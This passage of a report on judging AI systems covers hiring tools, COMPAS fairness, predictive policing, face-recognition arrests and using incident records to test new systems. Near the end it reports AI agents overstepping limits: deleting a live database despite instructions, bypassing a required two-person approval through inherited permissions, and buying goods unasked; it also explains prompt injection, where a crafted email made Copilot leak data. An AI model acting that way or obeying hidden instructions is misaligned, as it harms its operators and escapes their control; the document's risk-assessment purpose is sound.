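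Other places are moving away from compulsory audits or never required them. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before it had taken effect, and replaced it with narrower notice and disclosure duties that start in January 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green. In California, agencies handling a discrimination complaint may consider whether the employer tested for bias. This gives employers a reason to test without prescribing a particular test, and may avoid the narrowness of New York's audits.

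### What a new hiring system should have to show

Employers should first ask for evidence that the scores predict performance in the job, including who judged that performance and how. Past hiring decisions don't count as a measure of performance. Employers normally see the work only of people they hired, so a trial should also advance a small random sample of low scorers, without telling interviewers their scores. If the low scorers do as well as the high scorers, the tool isn't identifying better candidates.

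The scores should also be stable. The vendor can check this by submitting the same application as a PDF and as plain text, moving it up and down the list, and running it again the following week. A video tool should also be tested with some answers in the wrong language. The swap tests come next, and should use the employer's real instructions and the exact version of the model. They should change names and less obvious signs of an applicant's background, including colleges, graduation years and gaps in employment. A model update is a reason to repeat the swap tests.

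Impact ratios are still worth calculating for each stage, using this employer's own applicants. They are most useful alongside a comparison of how often the tool selects capable people from each group. For both, the employer will need data on age, sex, race and disability, collected with consent and stored where neither the model nor the recruiters can access it.

Finally, the system should log whether each feature was switched on, which version scored the applicant, what the score was and who made the decision. Three years into the Workday case, the two sides are still arguing over whether the software scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. The contract should give the employer access to these logs and to the vendor's raw test results, because a vendor's summary of its own bias testing will be of little use in court.

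## What the criminal justice record shows

Vendors rarely let outsiders see how a hiring tool scored anyone. By contrast, court and arrest records are public in much of the United States, so journalists could collect thousands of defendants' risk scores and compare them with the defendants' later records. Their findings started a debate about fairness that anyone buying a risk score needs to understand.

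### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

Northpointe, now called equivant, sells COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014, then searched public records for new arrests within two years. They treated any score above 4 as flagging the defendant as a risk for reoffending.

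| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it flagged Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that a fair score is equally predictive for both groups. The positive predictive values for the two groups were indeed close.

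ProPublica's reporters dropped people they could not follow for two years, but mistakenly kept those who had already reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the positive predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

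### Why both standards cannot hold

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that no score could meet both sides' demands in Broward County. The proof uses only the four cells of a confusion matrix. Let p be the base rate, FPR the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the positive predictive value.

1. In a group of N people, p × N reoffend. The score correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N of them.
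2. The other (1 − p) × N people do not reoffend. The score wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N of them.
3. PPV is the share of flags that are right, so the number of wrong flags divided by the number of right flags is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.
4. Putting the counts from steps 1 and 2 into step 3 and rearranging gives:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates. Here is an invented score applied to 1,000 people in each of two groups:

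| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Right flags (60% of those who reoffend) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags (40% of all flags) | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or 17% |

The developer could raise group B's false positive rate to 40% by wrongly flagging 280 of its members. But if correct flags stayed at 180, only 39% of group B's flags would be correct, compared with 60% of group A's. A judge would have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

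Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups among people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even approximately meeting all three requires data that approximately fit one of those two cases. The theorem also covers risk estimates made by people, so removing the software would not remove the conflict.

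The proof means that somebody has to choose which error matters more, not that COMPAS is fair. The choice should depend on what a flag does to people. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a flag brings a harsher penalty. If each flag in Broward County added 30 days in jail, then among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants would serve an average of 13.5 extra days and White defendants 7. When a flag brings extra support instead, a false positive is much less harmful, and the case for prioritizing equal predictive value is stronger.

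Both standards also treat a new arrest as a reliable proxy for a new crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing. A score could then satisfy either side's test and still overstate the risk that Black defendants pose.

### How COMPAS compared with simpler predictions

The fairness dispute drew attention away from how weak the predictions were. On a measure much like AUROC, the three COMPAS risk levels scored 63.6%. Northpointe's own study reported 68% and cited a rule of thumb that satisfactory accuracy begins at 70%. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime did so. Such a low figure is typical of predictions about rare events.

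Broward County made matters worse by not using the separate version of the system that Northpointe sold for women. Among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS's predictions with those of volunteers recruited online. Each volunteer read short descriptions of defendants and guessed which would reoffend. The pooled guesses were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65%. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions also reached 67%. Several of the reports filed under *Incident 11* in the AI Incident Database cover the study.

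The company, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the study had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of these measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. That correction is fair, but it doesn't explain why a two-factor formula did just as well. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem raised a stronger objection in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). They repeated the original result, then found that people did worse than algorithms when they weren't told after each guess whether they had been right. Judges seldom get that feedback, so the volunteers' score is poor evidence that judges would do as well unaided. The two-factor formula is still a sensible minimum for any commercial product to beat.

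### What judges did with the scores

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) argues that tests of legal AI should reflect how people will use it. For a risk score, this means looking at what judges do after they receive it.

The most optimistic estimates come from a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues. The paper used New York City records to estimate what would happen if an algorithm chose which defendants to release before trial. The city could have cut pretrial failures, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures. Racial disparities could have fallen too. These gains assume that the court follows the algorithm's ranking of defendants.

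In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, but they often didn't follow it. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases and found a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose somewhat. Once Stevenson accounted for different trends across regions, the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

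Alex Albright studied the same reform in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) and found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation to release defendants without cash bail when a moderate-risk defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was White. An audit of the score alone could not have detected this disparity, because it arose when judges overrode the recommendation.

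Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores, but no robust evidence of less reoffending. Judges' leniency towards young defendants was part of the reason. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but many judges also consider it a reason for mercy, so they only partly shared the goal the tool was designed for.

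Some results are more favourable. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, CarlyWill Sloan, George Naufal and Heather Caspers found that after a large Texas county introduced a risk score, judges released more people without requiring money and detained fewer. Poor defendants appeared to benefit most. Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there were signs of a small rise in nonviolent crime. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw a risk score in only some cases. The score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions.

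The evidence doesn't support a general claim that risk scores increase or reduce jail populations. Local rules and judges' habits seem to matter at least as much as the formula. A county that wants fewer people in jail might achieve more by changing its bail rules than by buying a better score.

### Predictive policing and its own data

A risk score used in court has little influence on which crimes are recorded, but software that directs police patrols can change the records because police find more offences where they look. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe this as a loop in which the system's decisions determine its future training data.

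Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police record 12 offences in the first and 10 in the second during January. The software sends an extra patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds five more offences there each month. By the end of December, the records show 199 offences in the first neighbourhood and 120 in the second. The gap has grown from 20% to 66% although actual crime is the same in both, and each month's figures appear to confirm the forecast.

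In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial predictive policing product, to drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that Black and White residents used drugs at similar rates, but the software would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White ones. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would raise recorded crime by 20% in the places they visited, the software predicted still higher crime rates there.

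This was a simulation, and PredPol's makers said they did not use drug offences for this reason. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, PredPol co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham and two colleagues later found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between patrols guided by the algorithm and patrols guided by human analysts. It is reassuring that switching from analysts to software did not appear to make the racial mix of arrests worse, but the analysts may have had the same bias, since they also worked from police records.

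The Markup, a technology newsroom, examined 23,631 predictions that the company, later renamed Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Patrols can make a good forecast look wrong by deterring the crime, but a Plainfield police captain said officers had rarely used the predictions, so deterrence can't explain much of the result.

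Pagan and colleagues point out that this kind of feedback loop doesn't occur if new data enter the training set regardless of the system's decisions. A developer can come closer to meeting that condition by training on crimes that victims report and leaving out offences that patrols discover. But victims don't report every crime, and those who distrust the police may report fewer.

### How a face match becomes an arrest

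Police departments commonly tell officers to treat a face-recognition match only as a lead. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a June press release from the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that American police are known to have wrongly arrested 15 people after relying on a false match.

Other counts differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. An earlier ACLU list has 14 names but omits Jason Vernau of Miami. He is one of eight people in a Washington Post investigation recorded in the AI Incident Database.

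The true number is probably higher, because defendants often don't know that police used the software. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of the Post's findings, Miami police ran 2,500 searches from 2020 to 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7% of the defendants were told about the software.

The Florida case shows how a weak lead can help police get a warrant. Someone had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. A sheriff's employee ran grainy surveillance photographs through the software, which returned Robert Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked Dillon from a set of photographs, and police used the match and the worker's choice to get a warrant. According to the ACLU, which represents Dillon, police did not tell the court that a McDonald's employee had described the suspect as a regular customer.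 Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and a search of licence-plate reader records had found no sign of his car near the restaurant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The witness's identification only seemed independent, because the software had already selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the pictures. If an innocent suspect appears in a line-up of six photographs that all look equally like the culprit, a witness who is guessing will pick the suspect one time in six. If the software chose the suspect as a lookalike and police chose the other five at random, the witness might pick the suspect nearly every time. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler link tainted line-ups to at least seven of the arrests.

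Information about a match can also disappear as people pass it on. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank investigator emailed a suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face recognition search and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" Williams. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

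Basic checks would have cleared many of the people arrested. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect in his New York case. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that some officers called uncorroborated results a "100% match". This automation bias helps explain why a warning on the printout was not enough.

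### Why laboratory accuracy did not predict the arrests

In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best facial recognition algorithms find the right person in more than 99% of searches with good-quality mugshots. That figure applies only when the person is in the database. A detective may be searching for a thief whom police have never photographed, and if the thief isn't in the database, every candidate the algorithm returns is wrong.

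Larger databases also contain more lookalikes. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of 10 million photographs would produce about ten false matches, and the closest might look very convincing. Poor lighting and low resolution make errors more likely. The ACLU adds that testing has repeatedly found more false matches for people of colour, women, and older and younger people. Seven of the eight people in the Post's investigation were Black.

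A more accurate algorithm would produce fewer false matches, but those that remained would probably be closer lookalikes, so witnesses and officers would find them harder to reject. Laboratory tests also don't cover the points where police could have caught the error: the line-up, the warrant application and the alibi check that was never made.

### Lawsuits and changes of policy

Under Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police wrongly arrested in 2020, officers may not request an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has enacted a similar rule. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that Detroit's face-recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023. Any fall in wrongful arrests there could therefore come from fewer searches as well as better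 investigations.

The Detroit rule is stronger than a general instruction to corroborate a match because it excludes the kind of corroboration that had failed. Wessler (2024) had argued in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that officers who follow such a warning can make the problem worse by taking the match straight to a witness.

Other departments had weak rules or did not follow the ones they had. A Reno officer arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system produced a false match. The officer testified that the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The casino settled, and a judge allowed Killinger to add the city to the lawsuit over its training.

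A November 2026 ruling in a wrongful-arrest suit may have wider effects. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face match, although Osorio was not at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether he is liable. According to the complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads.

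People wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match can still lose in court. SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest* reports that a judge dismissed Woodruff's suit against Detroit police after finding that the arresting officer did not know the match was flawed. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail over a case in Fargo, North Dakota, sued in September 2026. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports her allegation that police treated the match as enough to justify an arrest.

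### AI-written police reports

Police are also adopting software that drafts reports from body-camera audio. It resembles a medical scribe, but prosecutors and judges may use its reports to decide whether someone goes to jail. Police in Heber City, Utah, told the television station Fox 13 that the software had drafted a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Anyone reading the draft would notice that error, but they might miss a more plausible one, such as a line of film dialogue about a gun.

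AI software that drafts police reports is sold mainly as a way to save time. Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found in 2024 that the software did not make report writing faster. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One, a leading product from the body-camera company Axon, did not keep its original drafts, so a defence lawyer could not tell which words came from the officer. A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to disclose the use of AI in a report and to keep the first draft. Public evidence is still too limited to show how often errors in these drafts affect a case.

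### What a new system should have to show

A vendor selling a risk score should first show, using recent local cases, that the score beats a formula based on age and previous convictions. The court should then ask for the full confusion matrix for each group, at the threshold judges will use, and publish its reasons for choosing one fairness standard over another. Amsterdam later faced the same choice when it built a model to detect welfare fraud. Before relying on the score, the court should run a trial in which judges see it in only some cases, and record every override. The trial should measure detention, missed court dates and new arrests, since a score may change one without improving the others.

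To evaluate patrol software, a department needs a record of forecasts made before the crimes happened, so it can compare their hit rate with that of a simple map of last year's reports. It can also send some patrols to randomly chosen areas. If those patrols find about as much crime as patrols in the forecast areas, the software is probably just directing officers to places they already watched.

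The most informative test of face recognition uses blurred and badly lit images like those detectives have, and includes many searches for people who are not in the database. The vendor should report how often the software returns a convincing match to the wrong person. Before seeking a warrant, police should have evidence that doesn't depend on resemblance, such as phone location or fingerprints, and should check whether the person could have been at the crime scene. In the warrant application, they should tell the judge who ran the search, the quality of the image and any evidence against the match. The defendant should get the same information.

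A department that wants AI-written reports should compare a sample of drafts with the recordings. It should also have officers write down what they remember before they see the draft. Otherwise, an officer may later testify from a memory that the software helped create.

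## Judging whether a past failure applies to a new system

Anyone buying a risk score, a hiring tool or face recognition can find many cases where a similar product failed. Many of those cases won't apply to the product they are considering, and some that do will come from another field. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) treats transferability, the degree to which one system's failure is evidence about another's risks, as a set of conditional questions. What circumstances made the failure possible? Does the new system share them? Would anything prevent the same outcome there?

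Face recognition that unlocks a phone uses much the same technology as a police face search, but the wrongful arrests depended on searches of huge photograph collections and on officers acting on the matches. A phone compares its holder with one stored face, and nobody makes an arrest based on the result. A school district that used a spreadsheet to rank pupils for tutoring by how much help they received last year would repeat the mechanism behind the failure of the care-management score that predicted cost, even though the two share no technology. Pupils whose schools offered little help would seem to need little.

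A safeguard can also keep a past failure from applying to a new system. One participant in Tang and colleagues' user study pointed out that a case about missing consent may not apply to a company that already obtains informed consent. But the safeguard has to stop that particular failure, and Tang and colleagues note that recording that a safeguard exists doesn't show that it would.

### Tools that bring past cases to designers

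Designers can only ask these questions about cases they have found, and several research tools are meant to help with the search. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) catalogues harmful consequences of digital technology, drawn from four technology news outlets. Language models pick out relevant articles, summarise the harm and file it under a heading such as health or politics. The researchers checked 50 summaries and judged 42 accurate.

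Nine computer scientists tested BLIP by listing harmful consequences of technology in their own field, first from memory, then with a web search and finally with BLIP. The last step added an average of seven consequences. Everyone used BLIP last, so part of the gain may have come from simply trying again, although participants had moved on only after running out of ideas. Six other researchers tried BLIP on their current projects, and all found several relevant consequences.

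*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that works inside the program where a developer writes instructions for a language model. It compares the instructions with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database and displays the most similar ones. A language model also suggests who might use the product, who else it might affect and how it could harm them.

The researchers randomly assigned 42 Google employees to use the full tool, a lighter version or a written guide to imagining harms. Participants listed possible harms from an email summariser, practised with their assigned aid on another product, then listed harms from an article summariser unaided. On average, people who had used the full tool listed 2.42 more harms for the article summariser than for the email summariser, those who had used the lighter version listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide listed almost the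 same number.

Seven researchers with experience in this work rated the harms, and the additional ones didn't raise the average likelihood or severity of people's lists. But the raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. For example, three of them scored the likelihood of a wrong summary damaging journalists' reputations as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4.

AHA! uses language models to write examples of how a planned system might harm particular groups of people, rather than retrieving past cases. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI means "responsible AI", groups AHA! with tools meant to widen the range of consequences developers consider. The generated examples can be useful prompts, but they are not evidence that any harm has occurred.

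### How RiskLens ranks incidents

Farsight relies on similar wording, which is a poor guide to similar risk. When participants worked on a maths tutor, for instance, it showed them general articles about chatbots making things up. RiskLens adds a comparison of named features. Tang and colleagues collected 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC repository and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies launch software. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, labelled every product and incident on eight features. RiskLens then scores each pairing of a product with an incident:

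score = σ(b + w₁m₁ + … + w₈m₈ + 0.503 × text similarity)

Each m is 1 if the two labels for a feature match and 0 if they don't, and each w is that feature's weight. The constant b sets the starting level, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. By default, the user sees the five incidents with the highest scores.

| Matching feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 |
| Application domain, such as healthcare | 1.058 |
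| Scale of operation | 0.940 |
| Deployment setting, such as a mobile app | 0.859 |
| Output type | 0.762 |
| Target user group | 0.650 |
| Model class | 0.632 |
| Interaction modality, such as voice | 0.489 |

An incident that matches on no feature might score 0.10. With the same text similarity, it would score about 0.51 if it matched on technology and domain, but only 0.26 if it matched on user group and interaction.

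The weights also depend on GPT-4o, which rated 50,000 pairs from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as contextual relevance and exploitability. The researchers fitted the formula to the averaged ratings. The large weight on technology therefore means that GPT-4o tended to rate a case as more relevant when the technology matched, not that failures recur more often in systems with the same technology.

To test the ranking, Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens's top five incidents with the top five from text matching alone, for 50 products left out of the training data. GPT-4o judged each pair without being told which method had produced which incident, and chose RiskLens's incident in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). When they compared only the top incident for 150 products added later, the figure was 85.3%.

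GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the results are less impressive than they look. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of 50 sampled pairs, which is somewhat reassuring, but the rater was one of the researchers. Preferring one incident to another also doesn't show that either is useful.

Individual comparisons are more informative. For a digital wallet, RiskLens selected a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The match is sensible even though the fields differ, because both products hold sensitive data. For a business intelligence product, though, GPT-4o picked the case found by text matching, a dispute over naviHealth's use of AI to deny nursing care. RiskLens did not make this match, although both systems could drive consequential decisions.

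Tang and colleagues later added 13 features suggested by their user study, including the failure mechanism and existing safeguards. GPT-4o then preferred RiskLens in 91.4% of comparisons, but the researchers had also changed the judging criteria to reflect users' concerns, so the increase from 86.2% can't be attributed to the new features alone. In the expanded formula, a shared failure mechanism has a weight of only 0.356, while matches on deployment setting, domain and technology together add 2.45. A designer looking for shared mechanisms should therefore read well past the top five results.

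In the user study, 21 people with AI experience, including graduate students and researchers, each chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks. They then used RiskLens and could revise the diagram. On average they rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. One participant said the first judgement had been "just like a gut feeling" and that the sources made it "more defensible".

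The participants rated their own work, and no control group revised its plans without RiskLens. People given another hour to think might also prefer their second attempt. A judgement that is easier to defend is useful in a meeting, but showing that the tool improved the plans would require independent experts to compare them.

### Whether seeing incidents changes what people do

The record so far doesn't support the strong claim in the AI Incident Database's *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* that the archive stands ready to ensure that failures of imagination "can only happen once". Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, point out that Google software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015 and Meta software labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021, after the database had launched. They blame developers'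 lack of awareness. That may be right, but developers who know about a failure can also lack the time or authority to prevent another.

Feffer and colleagues tested the database in a graduate course at Carnegie Mellon University. Students browsed ten incidents each, analysed one, then worked in teams to find and submit a case the database lacked. Two-thirds said the exercise made them more motivated to take the course. Among the 30 who completed questionnaires before and after, priorities shifted towards safety and accountability and away from fairness, privacy and transparency. The study had no control group. Two researchers also helped teach the course, so some students may have given answers they thought their teachers wanted.

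Farsight's randomised study is better evidence, but it can't isolate the effect of real incidents because both versions of the tool also showed harms written by a language model. Participants rated the incident panel lower than the other features. Some said its cases weren't relevant, and others disliked having to read outside articles. Well-chosen incidents could plausibly improve foresight, but none of these studies tracked whether participants later built anything differently.

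### Whether old records can foresee new technology

Records of failures in risk scores and résumé screeners may still be relevant to agents that write code or spend money. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 695 incidents from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, using a definition of an agent broad enough to include chatbots. In 453 cases a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, and in the other 242 the system took the lead. The researchers sorted the failures into 12 types, and all 12 occurred in both groups.

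This is weaker support for old records than it seems. The researchers developed the types from the whole collection, so broad types were likely to cover both groups, and Wang and colleagues themselves call the overlap a property of their classification. The way each failure changed is more useful to a designer:

| Failure | With a person involved throughout | With the system taking the lead |
|---|---|---|
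| Going beyond the request | An image tool asked for a more professional headshot gave an Asian student lighter skin and blue eyes | An agent asked to find cheap eggs bought a dozen |
| An error nobody notices | A consultancy's report to the Australian government contained invented research | A faulty access check written by a coding agent reached more than 170 applications |
| No time to intervene | A phone notification announced the winner of a darts final before the match | An agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds |
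| Authority used beyond its purpose | An assistant kept returning code whose owners had since made it private | An agent used an engineer's access to bypass a required approval |

Robodebt had already shown that automation can spread a fault faster than people can correct it. A designer who knew that case could have foreseen the danger of an agent acting too quickly, though perhaps not that it could do the damage in nine seconds. The approval case is harder to anticipate from older records. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off for changes to a live system. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A buyer who asked only whether a second person had to approve changes would have been told yes, without learning that the agent could bypass that approval.

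Failures in more complex products show a similar mix. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in systems that combine several components, such as a search tool and a language model. In one, an update changed how the system encoded its documents but not how it encoded users' questions. As a result, the search tool returned irrelevant documents, and for nine days the language model used them to write fluent but wrong answers.

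This resembles distribution shift, but the change happens inside the product. Such quiet failures made up 51% of the incidents and took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The newer difficulty is that components can each pass their own checks but fail in combination. About a third of the incidents came from anonymised company reports, which outsiders can't easily verify.

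Prompt injection is more clearly a new kind of failure. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. An ordinary risk score doesn't have this weakness because it can't follow instructions in its data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes a 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, though there was no documented harm to customers.

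The registry's 487 records distinguish real harm from demonstrations of what could happen. Of 285 research demonstrations and responsibly disclosed weaknesses, only five involved real harm, compared with 87 of 92 failures that had no attacker. In one failure with no attacker, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to make changes. Like other incident counts, these figures aren't failure rates, and the researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Still, a developer who studied only attacks would miss a large group of harmful failures.

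Old records therefore seem to be fairly good guides to what kind of thing will go wrong, but poor guides to how quickly or by what route. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public reports of agent incidents usually omit sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning and browser history. Without this material, an analyst may be unable to tell whether the agent misunderstood its task or obeyed malicious text, and so may not know which condition to look for in a new system.

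### When a vivid case gets too much weight

A memorable incident can also distract people from more common problems. Feffer and colleagues suspect that their students' priorities shifted because the database contained so many incidents like self-driving car accidents. If so, the students were learning about what was in the database as well as about the risks of AI.

Suppose that, in every 100,000 notes, an AI scribe invents drug use in 2 and omits an allergy in 500. Staff who have just read about the Australian patient and the psychedelic mushrooms might spend most of their checking time looking for invented details rather than the more common omissions. One Farsight participant similarly worried that warnings without remedies could displace "more impactful efforts". A good precaution is to record separately whether a failure is possible and how likely it is in the new system. The past case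 helps establish that it is possible, but the estimate of its likelihood should come from local tests or reliable usage figures.

### Sorting the cases

The following procedure needs only a shared document and two people who know the planned system:

1. Write the failure as a chain of conditions, using the cause analysis where one exists. Mark any condition that is a guess.
2. For each condition, record whether the new system has it and how anyone knows.
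3. Look for a safeguard that would break the chain, and record who tested it against this failure.
4. Choose a verdict. The case applies if the new system has the conditions and no tested safeguard breaks the chain. It does not apply if a necessary condition is missing or a tested safeguard stops the failure. Anything else is unknown.
5. Have the second person sort the cases independently, then discuss the differences. The poor agreement among Farsight's raters suggests there will be some.

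Here is how an invented benefits office might sort four cases before buying an agent that reads claimants' payslips and updates their income records:

| Past case | Verdict | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averaging | Applies | The agent splits monthly pay evenly across fortnights, whatever days the person worked |
| Email that could make Copilot leak data | Applies | Claimants upload documents, and nobody has tested whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in them |
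| Replit's deleted database | Does not apply | The database blocks deletions and overwriting by the agent, and the office's engineers have tested this |
| Kiro's bypassed approval | Unknown | The vendor hasn't said whether the agent works through a staff member's account |

Robodebt applies even though the new agent never sees annual tax data, because the mechanism is the same.

Each unknown should be assigned to a named person, with a deadline and a question or test that would settle it. If the possible harm is serious, the office should assume the case applies until it has an answer. When the office decides that a case does not apply, it should record what would reopen that decision. For the deleted database, that would include any change to the agent's permissions, even a temporary one to fix a fault.

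## Turning past failures into tests

When a past case applies to a new system, or nobody yet knows whether it does, the next step is a test. A usable requirement has a measure, a threshold that the buyer sets before seeing any results, and a consequence if the system misses the threshold. A requirement like "Don't miss emergencies" is too vague to test.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it written cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going straight to an emergency department. A hospital buying a similar tool could turn this failure into a test: "We will switch the assistant on only if it gives a less urgent level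 to fewer than 5% of the patients whom our clinicians class as emergencies."

A model's result can depend on how strictly its answers are scored. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage advice for Nigerian primary care, scored three models on patients who needed immediate referral. All three got 100% on a lenient measure, but the small model Llama 3.1 8B got 23% on a strict one, apparently because it often recommended something less urgent that the lenient measure still accepted.

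A limit on missed emergencies needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms, since a tool that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss an emergency. The hospital should set both limits before testing begins, because a team that has spent a year on a project can easily find reasons to accept a 7% miss rate after seeing that result.

### Choosing what to test first

Hospitals borrowed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for ranking possible failures, from the aerospace and car industries. People with different jobs map a process step by step and list how each step could fail. They score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. They multiply these scores to get a risk priority number.

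*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* scores an AI tool in a clinical workflow this way. Three of its rows are:

| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction because the model isn't robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| A person misinterprets the data | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Wrong prediction because of a hardware fault | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

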